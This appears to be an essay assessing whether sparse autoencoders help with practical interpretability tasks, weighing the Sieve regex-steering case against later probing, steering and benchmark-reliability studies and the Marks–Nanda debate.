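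Members of the team also continued to use SAEs for discovery. Smith and Nanda supervised a project that applied them to collections of text, for example to find how two datasets differ or which properties tend to occur together. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), which Nanda and Arthur Conmy co-wrote, compared SAEs with language models that describe in words how two models' behaviour differs, and here too the simpler method was competitive.

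By mid-2026 the team was using language models for this work. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes simple agents that write their own prompts to search for differences between two models, and reports that they reliably find interesting ones. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists it as one of five updates the team published around that time. The others concern models that detect they are being tested and the effects of fine-tuning on safety. None of the five titles mentions SAEs.

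## Do the later findings contradict Sieve?

None of the three negative studies from 2025 repeated Sieve's experiment, so none refutes its measurements. But they are relevant to why SAEs outperformed the alternatives in that experiment, and to whether we should expect SAEs to do so on a different problem.

### A simple concept

Kantamneni and colleagues name Sieve as one of three cases in which SAEs helped with a practical task. The others are Marks's SHIFT and a study that used SAEs to find undesirable features in a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. They call the results promising, but note that each concerns a single example and that the baselines vary in rigour.

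Smith and colleagues were less impressed. They cited Sieve as an example of success in "somewhat niche or contrived settings", because "is a regex" is a fairly simple concept that SAEs probably capture easily.

Calling Sieve "contrived" is unfair, since Benchify had the problem before anyone suggested an SAE. The point about simplicity is stronger. Smith and colleagues saw the same pattern in the study of 113 datasets, where SAE probes did better on simple questions that matched a single latent than on subtle ones.

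Later work suggests that SAEs are also more likely to learn a concept if it is common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions at a time, then trained four types of SAE to recover the directions. When some directions appeared far more often than others, as concepts do in real text, three types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

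The Sieve team trained TopK SAEs on Python code for its Llama model, so the SAEs had a good chance of learning a clean regex latent. A rarer coding habit might not have had a clean latent. But the SAE for Gemma came from a general-purpose collection, so a regex latent can form without training an SAE specifically on Python code.

More recent research rarely cites Sieve. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs and does not cite it. Neither do Korznikov and colleagues, or the 2026 papers on SAE steering and benchmark reliability discussed below.

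### What each study tested

| Study | Task | Kind of concept | Labelled data | Baselines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | Keep regexes out of test code | One simple concept with its own notation | None ready-made; the researchers put together their own | Contrastive vectors, probe steering | SAE steering won |
| Wu and colleagues | Add a concept to answers, or detect it in text | 500 concepts taken from SAE labels | 144 generated examples per concept | Prompting, fine-tuning, difference in means, probes | SAE steering scored far below prompting |
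| Kantamneni and colleagues | Answer yes-or-no questions about text | 113 questions, from simple to subtle | 2 to 1,024 examples | Five methods on raw activations | SAE probes gave no consistent gain |
| Smith and colleagues | Detect harmful intent | One broad concept | 4,046 training examples | Dense linear probe | SAE probes did worse, especially OOD |

Only Wu and colleagues tested steering, and they tested the opposite of what Benchify needed. Their benchmark, AxBench, rewards a model for bringing up a subject unrelated to the question. For example, when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) ran AxBench for *Steering LLMs?*, they turned up an alcohol latent and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir", added a warning about excessive drinking, and scored 1.5 out of 2.

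Conditional steering would do badly on this test because a question about French greetings doesn't activate an alcohol latent, so the steering would never switch on. AxBench is therefore weak evidence about conditional steering, which is probably what kept Sieve's side effects small.

The two probing studies differ from Sieve in how much they demand of the SAE. A probe that reads only latents loses whatever the SAE failed to capture. Sieve's edit keeps it. If steering changes the activation of one latent from aᵢ to aᵢ′, the new activation is

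x′ = x + (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) dᵢ

where dᵢ is that latent's direction. The original x is still there in full, including everything the SAE could not rebuild. Sieve therefore needed one good latent, not a good dictionary, and an SAE that performs poorly across 113 questions may still have one.

A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post pointed out that a benchmark's definition of harmful intent may not quite match the language model's own concept. A linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels learns the benchmark's definition, even though an SAE may have found the model's concept. The commenter thought it would be stronger evidence against SAEs if they failed to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse. Sieve's task is closer to predicting behaviour, because the regex latent had to detect what the model was about to write.

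### Does an SAE help when labels are scarce?

Marks attributed Sieve's result partly to the difficulty of getting good labelled data, and Kantamneni and colleagues also describe Sieve as a setting with scarce supervised data. In their own test with small training sets, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe on up to 40 of the 113 datasets, but on average gained nothing from having the option. If a shortage of examples were enough to give SAEs an advantage, the advantage should have appeared in this test.

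Smith and colleagues summarized the same study more favorably, writing that SAE probes had an advantage when labels were highly corrupted and potentially when data were scarce. Their summary may reflect an earlier stage of the work, since *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the final results as "substantially more negative".

Goodfire criticizes both studies for using clean labels and test data that resembled the training data, which is only partly fair. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels in one experiment, and both groups tested on data that differed from the training data. But neither tested the Sieve researchers' situation, where people have to invent the examples and may introduce a misleading pattern without noticing.

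There is a bigger gap between the scarce-data test and Sieve, which is that a direction can be good for detecting a concept and bad for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen mention the general reason, which comes from brain imaging. Suppose an activation has two numbers:

x = (r + n, n)

Here r is the strength of the signal that a regex is coming, and n measures something unrelated, such as the length of the function. The best probe is w = (1, −1), because n cancels and w · x = r. But a regex changes only the first coordinate of x, so the right steering direction is (1, 0). Steering along w would also change the model's record of the function's length.

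This fits the AxBench results, where linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but were the worst for steering. It could also explain why steering with SAEs beat steering with probes in Sieve, even if the probes had plenty of good data. An SAE learns one direction for detecting a concept and another for reconstructing the activation, and Sieve steered with the reconstruction direction.

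This doesn't explain why SAEs beat contrastive vectors. If functions are equally long in both sets of examples, subtracting one average from the other gives a multiple of (1, 0). If the regex examples are longer, the vector also has a length component. Poor examples could therefore explain why contrastive vectors did worse, but so could the switch in conditional steering, and the scarce-data test doesn't distinguish between them.

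### Marks and Nanda on what the failures mean

Marks and Nanda argued about the negative results on X, and Marks copied the exchange into the comments under Smith and colleagues' post. Nanda said researchers had hoped that SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and ideally break activations down completely. He still thought the first was promising. He thought the probing work had tested the other two, because a complete and crisp breakdown should have done better at probing.

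Marks disagreed. He said that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalize much better than a dense probe. For example, a perfect SAE would have a latent for question marks as well as latents for violence and danger. If only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a sparse probe might well rely on the question-mark latent and then fail on new data. In his view, the experiments tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

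Nanda replied that the probing result was only one reason he had changed his mind, and repeated his team's argument that good uses for SAEs should not be so hard to find. He added that the size of the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Marks seems to be right about the logic of the experiment, and Smith and colleagues had come to a similar view. They wrote that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that a perfect SAE should outperform a linear probe out of distribution.

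But this objection doesn't refute Nanda's main argument, which is based on how rarely SAEs have succeeded at anything practical, and one more success like Sieve changes that record only slightly.

Marks did accept one kind of OOD probing as a fair test, in which a person uses their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar by having a language model discard latents that looked irrelevant, but it helped only a little. Sieve also relied on a deliberate choice of latents, so it is closer to the test Marks accepted than most of the probing experiments are.

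He also argued that people were drawing too narrow a conclusion from strong baselines. When a method that doesn't involve interpretability beats an SAE, he said, people should think less of interpretability as a whole. He counts a linear probe as such a method if it is used only as a classifier and nobody uses its direction. Arthur Conmy mostly agreed and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but he still thought SAEs had delivered too little for the effort the field had put into them.

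By Marks's reasoning, it matters which baseline might have matched Sieve. If rejection sampling would have worked just as well, Benchify did not need interpretability at all. If a linear probe would have steered as well as the SAE, Benchify could have used the probe instead, but that would still be interpretability, because steering uses the probe's direction.

### Steering with better latents

Jørgensen and Hansen returned to AxBench in May 2026 because they suspected that Wu and colleagues had steered with badly labelled latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma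 2 chat model with the matched latents, choosing a strength for each one.

With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA fine-tuning. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and the latents' original labels, the scores were about as low as those Wu and colleagues had reported. Much of the SAEs' poor performance on AxBench therefore seems to come from the choice of latents and labels.

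The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. The choice of topics also favours SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only those that had a good latent. A company like Benchify starts with a particular problem, and there may be no latent for it.

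Prompting still performed better. Jørgensen and Hansen call SAE steering "controlled damage" and think the damage makes it less useful in production. Their version steers at every token, so the criticism applies less to conditional steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with a public collection of SAEs. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 with open-source SAEs, but the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They also had trouble distinguishing latents for similar themes. Sieve used the same Llama model as Jørgensen and Hansen, but with SAEs trained on Python code, so its success doesn't show how well an off-the-shelf SAE would work.

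There is better evidence that individual latents have specific effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compared switching off latents that seemed to matter for tasks a model learns from examples in its prompt with switching off random sets of equally active latents. Removing the chosen latents hurt accuracy more in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. This supports the idea behind Sieve, but random latents are a much weaker baseline than a prompt or a contrastive vector.

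### Random dictionaries and unreliable benchmarks

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether SAEs need to learn their dictionaries at all. They trained some SAEs on Gemma and Llama activations with the decoder directions fixed at random values, and others with a random encoder. A third version could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version nearly matched ordinary SAEs:

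| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Even a "partly random" direction can reflect a lot of learning. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The smaller Gemma model's activations have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is enough to point clearly towards a concept.

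The fully random decoder is a harder test, and its results were mixed. It scored 0.57–0.62 at editing facts, against 0.72–0.74 for ordinary SAEs, so learned directions seem to help change a model's behaviour. But in one sparse-probing comparison both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Finding a latent that tracks regexes is therefore weak evidence that Sieve's SAE has uncovered a concept the model uses. This would not have mattered to Benchify as long as the steering worked. The result also affects two of the negative studies, which relied on sparse probing. If a random dictionary can do nearly as well as a learned one, a poor score on this test may be weak evidence of an SAE's quality, which is close to what Marks had argued. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate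 SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Two failed basic checks. One of these, based on SHIFT, scored 11 of 35 trained SAEs above an artificial SAE that represented the true features perfectly. The most reliable measure used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. When Chanin repeated it on the same SAE with different random seeds, the scores varied by only about 0.2%.

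This is reassuring about that measure's consistency, but Chanin was testing whether it can rank SAEs, and it separated similar ones poorly. In his artificial data, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest probing questions, although some had recovered the true features much better than others. That helps explain how sparse probing can be the most reliable measure available and still barely distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one. None of the six measures tests whether steering can suppress a habit in generated text, so Benchify could not have decided whether to use an SAE from its SAEBench scores.

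### Separating the switch from the dictionary

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that studies disagree about SAEs largely because they differ in their goals, baselines, labelled data and methods of intervention. Their clearest steering example is a benchmark for making Llama answer in a chosen language, where difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. Even here, they don't attribute the gap to the SAE alone, because the two methods acted on different layers.

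Results that favour SAEs call for the same caution. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that comparing constant steering with newer methods that have a switch tests the direction and the switch together. They suggest testing each source of directions with and without a switch, using the same labels and the same amount of tuning.

For Sieve, that would mean giving the contrastive vector its own rule for when to steer. If it then matched conditional SAE steering, the advantage would have come from the rule, and the SAE would mainly have saved the work of writing examples. If SAE steering still did better when both used the same rule, the advantage would have come from the SAE's direction.
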